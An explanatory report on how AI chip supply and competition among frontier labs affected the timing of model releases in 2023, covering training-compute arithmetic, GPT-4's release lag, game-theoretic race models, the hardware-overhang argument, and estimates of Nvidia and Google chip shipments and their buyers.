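# How chip shipments and competition between labs affected the timing of frontier AI models in 2023 and after

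## Frontier models, AI chips and the state of the field in 2023

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2023 the leading ones were large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. They can answer questions, write computer code or take a bar exam. Only a few companies, known in the field as frontier labs, trained frontier models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Google's AI division).

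Training such a model takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia dominates the business, and its leading chips in 2023 were the A100, which first shipped in 2020, and the H100, which followed in late 2022. Google designs its own chip, the TPU. In 2023, sales of AI chips rose several-fold while the labs competed to release the strongest model. Many forecasters took both facts as signs of when the next jump in capability would come. How reliable those signs were depends first on the steps between a chip leaving the factory and a model reaching its users.

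### From chip to product

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML produces the lithography machines that print the circuits, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). After fabrication, advanced packaging joins each processor to stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM). TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Supply is hard to increase quickly, and Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders.

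A shipment figure counts the chips a maker delivers in a given period, not the chips in use. To train one model, the buyer has to connect thousands of chips into a cluster, with a network fast enough for them to act as a single machine, and secure enough electricity, all of which takes time. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 25,000 H100s need about 32 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. At the time of Nvidia's press release of 21 March 2023 (Nvidia, 2023), the H100 had been shipping since the previous fall, and Meta and two small cloud companies already had it in service. But Microsoft's cloud offered it only in private preview, Oracle's offered it only in limited quantity, and Amazon's did not offer it yet.

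Once a cluster works, the lab can start pre-training, which runs the model through a dataset and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word better. This step takes far more computing than the later ones. In post-training, the lab tunes the model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the outputs human raters prefer. Staff and outsiders then test the model before the lab releases it.

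Labs need chips for more than a model's final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, with a median of 2.2, because of experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Answering users after release (inference) also takes computing, and according to Sastry and colleagues, most AI computing is used for inference. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it told customers that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". A forecaster who learns that a lab's cloud provider has received 100,000 chips therefore cannot assume that even half of them will be used for the next model.

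### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is its training compute: the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that go into it. For anyone who knows the hardware, the estimate is a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the top speed listed on its specification sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It is always well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models.

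OpenAI has not published the inputs for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the hardware and the training compute on grounds of safety and "the competitive landscape", so rivalry is itself part of the reason outsiders have to guess. The usual figures go back to Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a paywalled article from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. An anonymous repost of the figures, *GPT-4 Tokens*, lists about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization. The A100's peak is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. With values near the middle of those ranges:

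25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × (95 × 86,400) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ends of the reported ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵. The estimate is less certain than the narrow range makes it look, because only the A100's speed is a published number; the chip count, duration and utilization are second-hand. Epoch AI classes its own GPT-4 estimate as "Speculative", which means a 90% interval of about 31-fold in either direction. That interval is probably too wide here, since the same cluster would have had to run for eight years to reach the top of it, but a two-fold error would not be surprising.

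The low utilization is at least plausible. According to the repost, it was partly due to hardware failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved checkpoints. Cottier and colleagues note that BLOOM, a smaller open model, had one or two failures a week on 384 A100s. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 25,000 would have 65 to 130 a week.

An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 3.2 times the A100's peak. The table's H100 figures use the same 33% utilization as the A100 figures, which a lab new to the H100 might not reach.

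| | 25,000 A100s | 25,000 H100s, same model | 25,000 H100s, same duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 95 days | 30 days | 95 days |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Peak speeds depend on the number format. In the March 2023 press release, Nvidia advertised 32 petaflops for a server with eight H100s, or four times the speed per chip used above. That figure is for 8-bit numbers and includes the speedup from a shortcut that skips zeros. Nvidia's claim of "9x faster AI training" than the A100 also relied on the 8-bit format. A forecast that used the nine-fold figure for a lab still training in 16-bit would have been off by a factor of almost three.

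The choice between the table's last two columns matters more for timing. A lab with a faster cluster can finish the same model two months sooner, or it can train for as long as before and use three times the compute. Labs have mostly chosen more compute. Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018 among the most compute-intensive models and found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, while training time also grew, by 1.53-fold a year.

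By December 2025, Microsoft's Atlanta data center could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

### The main releases, November 2022 to December 2023

The dates are those on which people outside the developer could first use the model or, for Llama 2, download it.

| Date | Release | Developer |
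|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude | Anthropic |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard | Google |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Google |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| November 2023 | Grok (limited test) | xAI |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini (the largest version, Ultra, followed in February 2024) | Google |

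ChatGPT and Bard are chatbot products that run on models, while the other names refer mainly to models. The difference matters when counting "new models" because ChatGPT ran on a tuned version of GPT-3.5, and Google changed Bard's model more than once.

### What "timeline" can mean

Claims that AI timelines have shortened may refer to when a lab trains a model, when it releases the model, or when a capability first appears anywhere. These dates are far apart for GPT-4.

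OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the research around ChatGPT, gives 14 March 2023 as the public release date. In the seven months between, OpenAI tuned the model and had more than 50 outside experts test it for dangerous behavior. The model's ability to read images was released more slowly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), training ended in 2022, early access began in March 2023 and the broad release came in September 2023. A chart of release dates would therefore place image reading in autumn 2023, at least nine months after the system was trained.

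The date when a capability first appeared is the hardest of these dates to pin down. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pre-training, and that it did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after RLHF. So GPT-4 probably had most of that ability in August 2022, when nobody outside OpenAI could have known of it.

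In some cases a lab can predict when a capability will arrive. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its pass rate on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were close, except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Other abilities were not predictable from smaller models. On hindsight neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

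Cottier and colleagues date the H100's release to 21 September 2022, the month after GPT-4 finished training. GPT-4, the strongest model released in the first half of 2023, was therefore trained without H100s, and the chip boom of 2023 can have affected the timing of its release only through the computing needed to serve users.

### The two claims

One claim is that more chips bring the next model sooner. Sastry and colleagues review evidence that models have reliably become more capable as labs spent more compute on them, and that labs have had to queue for chips. If a lab already knows what it wants to train and lacks only the hardware, an earlier delivery should mean an earlier model. Patel and Wong came close to this view in July 2023. They considered training costs trivial for the largest firms, and wrote that the only limit was building up compute fast enough for researchers to get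 feedback and change the design.

Based on the GPT-4 figures, replacing every A100 with an H100 would have saved about 65 days of training, while the steps after training took some seven months. Chips speed up parts of those later steps too, but they do little to shorten the weeks outside experts spend looking for flaws. A lab may also use the gain to train a larger model, as the trend in training times suggests, in which case the extra chips lead to a better model at about the same date.

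The other claim is that rivalry brings models sooner. Patel and Wong called the build-up of compute "the new space race" and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 in the near term. OpenAI listed "Acceleration" among the risks it explored before releasing GPT-4. Rivalry could affect only the release date, if a lab cut testing short or shipped a model it had been holding back (whether ChatGPT was such a case is a question for the company records). It could also speed up development, if labs raised more money, ordered more chips and started training earlier.

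The effects of chip supply and competition are hard to tell apart because a lab that fears its rivals buys chips. Large orders and early models would therefore tend to occur together even if the chips had no effect on release dates. The most useful evidence comes from cases where only one of the two changed, such as a shortage that delayed deliveries while competition stayed just as strong, or a rival's launch that a lab had to answer with the chips it already had.

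## Theory: how rivalry and hardware supply could change the pace

Most formal work on the pace of AI treats rivalry and hardware supply separately. We can't use it to estimate how many weeks either factor shifted model releases in 2023, but it does clarify which assumptions would have to hold for either to matter, and what records would show it.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Later papers on AI races still build on this model or dispute it. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s*; otherwise it ends in a disaster for everyone. A team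 values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and takes precaution *s*. If the follower stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by taking a precaution just below *s* − Δ, and it then expects almost exactly *s* − Δ. It stands aside as long as

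*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Since *s* is also the leader's chance of success, the leader wants it as high as possible and chooses Δ/*e* (or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for this case.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken is 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, the follower expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing aside and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from overtaking, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader took a precaution of 0.5, the follower would overtake, because standing aside would be worth 0.25 and overtaking almost 0.3.

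The formula gives the most precaution the leader can take and still win, which is the level the leader would choose if it moved first. If both teams choose at the same time, any level from 0.2 to 0.4 is stable. A follower that expects to lose is no worse off if it takes little precaution, and the leader must then keep its own precaution low enough to beat it.

More teams raise the chance of disaster because the gap between the best two shrinks. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the average lead is µ/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. With µ and *e* both at 0.5, the formulas in *Racing to the precipice* put the chance of disaster at 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. *Racing to the precipice* describes it as surprising that information makes the race more dangerous.

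### What the model implies about speed

The model uses scores to determine which lab comes first, but not when. If we read a higher score as an earlier finish, the leader in the example has gained speed by giving up 0.6 of its precaution. We'd need to know how long full precautions take to convert that gain into months. With an already trained AI model like GPT-4, a lab could have gained at most the seven months between training and release, however fierce the competition.

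The model also implies that only a close rival makes a lab hurry. A lab with a wide lead can take full precautions and stay ahead even if dozens of weaker labs are trying to catch it, so the number of competitors is a poor measure of pressure.

The race has a single finish, and no one earns money before reaching it, whereas the labs of 2023 released models repeatedly, and a lab that lost one launch could win the next. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) partly address these limits by modelling a race with many development rounds. Teams that ignore safety move faster and avoid its cost. In the 2020 paper, teams also share revenue from the AI market in proportion to their speed, so hurrying can be profitable even when the finish is far away.

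For the question of chips, though, the model's most important omission is that teams cannot add capability once the race starts, so they can gain speed only by taking fewer precautions. A real lab that fears a rival can also raise money and order more hardware. The rivalry would then affect its purchases, perhaps without changing its testing.

### Adding a clock and growing compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the length of a future "takeoff period", which starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The period lasts 18 months when three labs race, and 69 months when they follow a common rule on research shares, chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

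That looks like an enormous effect of rivalry. But in Gan's model computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down does its later research on much more hardware. Research also has diminishing returns: four times the compute only doubles its pace. With his baseline numbers, a lab that gives a share *x* of its compute to capability research arrives after *T* months, where

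2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At the racing share of 50%, this formula gives 18 months. At 25% it gives 22.1 months, so a lab that halves its research effort arrives only about four months later. Increasing the time from 18 to 69 months would require a share of about 0.06%, which is nearly a halt. A milder easing of competition would therefore delay the date by far less than the full 51 months.

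I wouldn't treat the 18 months as a finding, and Gan doesn't either. He takes it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the labs' sensitivity to the prize so that racing labs choose a 50% share. The mechanism does carry over to 2023. When hardware grows quickly regardless of rivalry, changes in effort shift arrival dates less than proportionally. But if rivalry is the reason hardware grows so fast, the model leaves out one of rivalry's main effects.

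*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another recent model, reaches the opposite result about information from the 2013 paper. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. Holding back is harder when a firm can hide its progress until deployment, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, which is probably why knowing more only hurts them. Forecasters therefore cannot infer a race at full speed from a crowded field alone.

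### The hardware-overhang argument

Hardware overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the largest training runs. Firms can similarly have money that they could spend on training but have not yet spent. When Patel and Wong called training costs trivial for the largest firms in 2023, they implied that those firms could spend much more.

A successful product uses up slack, the room labs have to scale up before chips and power run short. Investors see the revenue, and labs pay for bigger training runs sooner than they otherwise would have. Once the slack is gone, growth has to wait for new factories and power plants, or for cheaper chips, so success that speeds up progress now should slow it later. Christiano (2023) used a version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had led a team at OpenAI that developed RLHF, and critics thought the work had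 hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful. He replied that slowing AI down now would mean faster scaling later, from a lower level of spending, and that this would undo most of the benefit.

A toy calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million in year 0, and spending triples every year until it reaches $10 billion, the most that investors will fund or power grids can support. Chips also get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Now suppose a hit product triples spending at the start and nothing else changes.

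| Size of run, relative to the largest in year 0 | Reached without the hit | Reached with the hit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 9 months |
| 400 times | 4.1 years | 4.0 years | under 2 months |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 years | 6.6 years | none |

The two paths merge once both reach the ceiling, because computing power then grows only as chips get cheaper. The nine-month gain therefore can't be applied to every later milestone, since the largest runs would not happen nine months earlier.

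The result depends on the ceiling staying where it is. If the hit also doubled the ceiling to $20 billion, say because it persuaded suppliers to build more capacity, the 1,000-fold run would come after 4.6 years and the gain would be two years instead of none. The timing therefore depends on whether the money goes to existing chips or to new factories. The same question came up over Sam Altman's chip plans. According to *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that a smaller compute overhang would make for a slower takeoff. Yet he was also trying to have far more chips built, which would add to the stock of hardware that better software could later use. In a discussion of the piece, one commenter objected that extra chips could bring the end of a takeoff closer without moving its start.

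Some ceiling on hardware spending seems likely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the second phase of Colossus, xAI's training cluster, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and that a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

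People who worry about AI risk have used the overhang argument as a reason to move fast, because using hardware as it becomes available would prevent a sudden jump in capability later. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls this "suicidal", because nobody is close to knowing how to make the resulting systems safe. That is a reason not to act on the argument, but it doesn't affect whether faster growth early on makes later growth slower.

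### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Christiano published his post on the forum LessWrong on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the discussion in the comments became an attempt to quantify the effect. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. They were estimating how much sooner AGI (AI with roughly human-level general ability) would arrive, not how much sooner the next model would. OpenAI had asked forecasters a related question about GPT-4 before releasing it.

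In the thread under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra AI investment by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and thought it could easily swing by half from year to year, with about half of that swing depending on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8–20% of the $50–125 billion swing due to products. He argued that this money would affect timelines three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, since more of it would go directly toward AGI. After adding a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race, he estimated that it had shortened timelines by 8 to 16 weeks.

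Christiano thought ChatGPT had gone viral because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also complained that if everyone credited each event this generously, the effects would add up to far more than the total to be explained. After Habryka explained how broadly he was counting investment, Christiano accepted that the $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. He estimated that this meant a speedup of one or two weeks, or less than one if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of one to four weeks. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

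We can check the conversion from dollars to weeks using the trend in training compute. If compute is permanently *x*% higher, each later milestone arrives earlier by however long compute normally takes to grow *x*%. Multiplying Epoch AI's growth rates for chips per run, chip speed and training time gives compute growth of about 3.6-fold a year.

| Assumption | Increase in compute | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
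| $10 billion out of $200–500 billion | 2–5% | 1–2 weeks |
| The same, with Habryka's multiplier of 3–5 | 6–25% | 2–9 weeks |
| $10 billion out of $50 billion | 20% | 7 weeks |
| Needed for Habryka's 8–16 weeks | 22–49% | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano's conversion holds up, but Habryka's multiplier alone produces only the bottom of Habryka's range. The higher values depend on the small chance of a transformed race, which nobody could estimate well in early 2023.

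The bottom of his range is easier to defend than it looks, though. Another commenter thought the investment total far too high. If four big companies each spent $50 billion, he reasoned, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI alone, at companies that employed 100,000 to 200,000 in total. His own guess was $50 billion for the big companies together. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, worth about seven weeks without any multiplier. (With a smaller total, of course, the $10 billion might be too high as well.)

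Christiano's point about GPT-4 gives a rough upper limit on ChatGPT's effect. GPT-4 came out 104 days, or about 15 weeks, after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by at most 15 weeks, and AGI by less than that if the overhang argument is even partly right. For the effect to be 16 weeks, GPT-4 would have had to come out later or attract less attention without ChatGPT. I think the most likely effect is two to nine weeks, but my confidence is low. Habryka, by contrast, raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after a report that it had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January, as a later comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows.

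Both men suspected that the number of weeks mattered less than how many new competitors ChatGPT would bring in.

### Why chips and rivalry are not independent

Rivalry adds to chip demand, because both new competitors and the labs that fear them buy chips. A forecaster who treats growing rivalry and growing shipments as separate reasons to expect faster progress may be counting one cause twice.

Chip supply also affects rivalry. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which falling costs let more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Cheaper computing thus brings in more teams, while the biggest spenders can stay ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms,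 the number of teams *n* rises, but the lead Δ, which determines how much the leader hurries, need not shrink.

Ignoring rivalry can cause a large error in the estimated effect of chips. In a simple example, chips have no effect on release dates, but each extra unit of rivalry makes a lab release one month earlier and take delivery of one extra batch of chips. Deliveries also vary because of luck at the factories, and rivalry and luck each account for half of the variation. An analyst who fits a line through release dates and deliveries will estimate that each extra batch brings the release forward by half a month. If luck instead accounts for nine-tenths of the variation, the false effect drops to a tenth of a month.

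Shortages therefore make it easier to separate the effect of chip supply from the effect of rivalry. When every chip sells immediately, total shipments depend mainly on what the factories can make, and extra demand lengthens the waiting list. The two effects are harder to separate for individual labs, because the labs that fear their rivals most may also pay the most to get chips sooner. Over a longer period, rivalry can again affect total shipments, because suppliers respond to the waiting list by expanding.

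Dates help as well: if a lab answers a rival's launch before any newly ordered chips can arrive, those chips cannot be the cause.

### What each theory predicts

The release lag here is the time from the end of training to public release.

| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Caution costs speed (Armstrong and colleagues) | Release lags shrink when a close rival is about to launch, but not when the lead is wide | Lags are the same however close the rival is |
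| Shared risk restrains labs (Fudenberg and Koh) | Labs slow down when they think the danger is high and can see each other's progress | Labs that think the danger is high, and can see each other's progress, race anyway |
| Chips are the limit | Labs whose chips arrive late fall behind similar labs whose chips arrive on time | Late chips make no difference to dates or capability |
| Hardware overhang | Spending on the largest runs jumps after a commercial hit, then grows more slowly | Growth stays just as fast for years after the jump |
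| Rivalry drives chip orders | Orders jump soon after a rival's launch, and shipments follow once factories expand | Orders do not react to launches |

A lab that receives chips early may use them to train a larger model instead of releasing one sooner, so a test of the chip-limit theory has to compare capability at release as well as release dates.

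## Shipment estimates: how many AI chips were sold in 2023, and to whom

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue but not how many chips it sold, so every shipment figure for 2023 is an estimate. A reasonable estimate is 900,000 H100s in calendar 2023, give or take about 150,000. Other published figures range from half a million to almost four million, mostly because they count different things.

### From revenue to chips

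Epoch AI estimates chip shipments from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into networking (the cables and switches between chips) and compute, which is mostly the chips. Compute revenue rose by a factor of 3.4, from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024, which ran roughly from February 2023 to January 2024.

Estimating the number of H100s sold from that revenue requires three more figures. About 97% of the revenue came from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud rental. H100s made up about 80% of the hardware revenue. Nvidia doesn't publish this split, but its executives discuss it on earnings calls, and they described H100 revenue as "much higher than A100" by January 2023. Nvidia earned an average of about $30,700 per H100 in 2023, the middle of a range from $27,000 to $35,000.

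$38.9 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 983,000 H100s

Epoch AI's own model, run in January 2026, estimates shipments quarter by quarter and gives a total of 889,000 H100s for calendar 2023. The simple estimate is 11% higher, but it covers Nvidia's fiscal 2024, which leaves out January 2023, when Nvidia was shipping perhaps 15,000 H100s a month, and includes January 2024, when it was shipping about 160,000. The model converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming steady sales within each fiscal quarter. Reversing that step gives about 1.04 million H100s for fiscal 2024, so the simple estimate is 5% lower than the model's for the same twelve months.

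The price per chip is the least certain input. At $35,000 per chip the simple estimate falls to 862,000 chips, and at $27,000 it rises to 1.12 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the H100s in an eight-chip server cost $24,000 each, while the complete server cost about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia sells some chips in complete servers and others without the server, so its revenue per chip was probably between those two figures. Adding up the model's 90% ranges for the four quarters gives a range of 751,000 to 1.05 million chips. This assumes that the errors in all four quarterly estimates go in the same direction, which is likely because the estimates share a price assumption.

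One good outside check comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its upgrade, the H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the next generation, it estimates 2.54 million, against Huang's 3 million. Errors of 8% and 15% are small for this kind of work. But Huang gave totals for three years of sales and did not say how many of the 4 million Hopper chips Nvidia sold in 2023. If the average price was already $25,000 that year, the simple estimate becomes 1.2 million.

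Shipment estimates have larger errors for companies that disclose less. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million.

### Far more computing power, but not many more chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, so an A100 counts as about 0.32. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is for training.

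| | Sold in 2022 | Sold in 2023 | 2023 sales in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 39,000 | 889,000 | 889,000 |
| H800 (version of the H100 for China) | 0 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| A100 | 702,000 | 193,000 | 61,000 |
| A800 (version of the A100 for China) | 28,000 | 93,000 | 29,000 |
| All four Nvidia chips | 769,000 | 1.29 million | 1.10 million |
| Google TPUs | no full-year estimate | 1.02 million | 193,000 |

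The number of Nvidia chips sold rose 1.7-fold in 2023, a slight overestimate because the 2022 count leaves out most of January. Their combined computing power rose 4.1-fold because Nvidia had replaced the A100 with a chip that was about three times as fast and cost two to three times as much. Claims that AI chip sales rose several-fold in 2023 are therefore correct for revenue and computing power, but not for the number of chips.

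The TPU row shows that raw chip counts can be misleading. Google took delivery of more TPUs than Nvidia sold H100s, but Google's million chips had the peak computing power of only 193,000 H100s. Most of the TPUs were v5es, small chips for running finished models. Each v5e cost Google about $2,700 and had a fifth of the H100's speed.

### Why the published counts disagree

The highest estimate, from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, is that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, almost three times the total in the table. Dividing the $38.9 billion of compute revenue by 3.76 million gives about $10,300 per chip, a third of the price of an H100. The TechInsights total must therefore include many cheaper GPUs of the kind that data centers use for video or for running small models.

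Epoch AI leaves those cheaper chips out and treats their revenue as zero, which slightly raises its own count. If the extra 2.5 million chips sold for, say, $2,000 each, they brought in $5 billion, or 13% of compute revenue, and the H100 count would be too high by a similar proportion, which is still within the error range. The 3.76 million figure is the wrong one to use for frontier training because it includes the cheaper chips.

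Omdia, a market-research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of 2023. That comes to about 300,000 chips if each weighs a little over 3 kilograms with its heatsink. Epoch AI's estimate for the quarter is 151,000 H100s and 32,000 H800s, or 183,000 Hopper chips in total. The lower count fits Nvidia's revenue better. At $30,700 each, 300,000 H100s would have cost $9.2 billion, and Nvidia's entire data-center revenue for the quarter ending in July 2023 was $10.3 billion, including networking and A100s. Omdia's weight per chip may have been too low. If 183,000 chips made up the 900 tons, each would account for about 5 kilograms, which would be possible if the shipments included other server parts.

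Omdia is also the source of the claim that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s, which some outlets reported for the third quarter of 2023 and others for the whole year. The claim comes from a chart of estimated H100 shipments in 2023 by customer, which circulated along with Omdia's comments on third-quarter sales, so the two were easy to confuse. The chart's twelve customers add up to 650,000 chips. Epoch AI counts 260,000 H100s for the third quarter, with an upper limit of 307,000, so the chart cannot describe a single quarter unless that count is too low by more than a factor of two. The chart's total does fit within the year's sales of 889,000. The figures for Chinese customers also suggest that the chart covers the full year. Omdia gives the four of them a total of 125,000 chips, which must have been H800s because US export rules did not allow Nvidia to sell them H100s, and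 the count of H800s for all of 2023 is 116,000.

The lowest figures come from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2023 that Nvidia was expected to ship about 550,000 H100s that year, mostly to American technology companies. Later that month it gave forecasts of about 500,000 for 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million for 2024. Epoch AI's later counts are 889,000 for 2023 and 2.67 million for 2024 (including H200s). If Nvidia had shipped only 550,000 in 2023, its average revenue per H100 would have been about $50,000, far more than any typical price reported at the time. Only 207,000 of the 889,000 had shipped by the end of June, so most of the difference comes from the second half of the year, when Nvidia's suppliers seem to have expanded faster than the newspaper's sources expected.

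### Who received the chips

After Microsoft and Meta, Omdia's chart lists Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent at 50,000 H100s each, and CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, at 40,000. Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, Lambda and Tesla follow with 15,000 to 30,000 each. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the chart because they rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Microsoft's 150,000 chips included those it set aside for OpenAI and those it rented to thousands of other customers.

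The cloud companies had secured some labs as customers by investing in them. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and was its exclusive cloud provider. In September 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which chose Amazon as its main cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Amazon's own chips. Google had also bought a stake in Anthropic and rented it computing power. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave and in Inflection, a lab planning a cluster of 22,000 H100s.

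In deals like these, much of the invested money returns to the investor as payment for computing. The lab gets hardware it could not have paid for out of revenue, and probably gets it sooner. Nvidia could sell every H100 it made in 2023, so the deals affected which labs got the chips rather than how many there were. A cloud company that fears a competitor's partner lab also has a reason to give its own partner lab more chips.

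Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much computing power a lab uses for frontier AI. Meta bought as many H100s as Microsoft, but it uses many of its GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and Facebook. According to outside estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), only about half of Meta's computing power went to frontier AI as late as mid-2025. A lab may also rent chips from a rival. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

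Chinese buyers received about 209,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2023, or 16% of the total, all of them A800s or H800s. The Financial Times reported in August that four Chinese companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, close to the 93,000 in the table. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to customs-based estimates from October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

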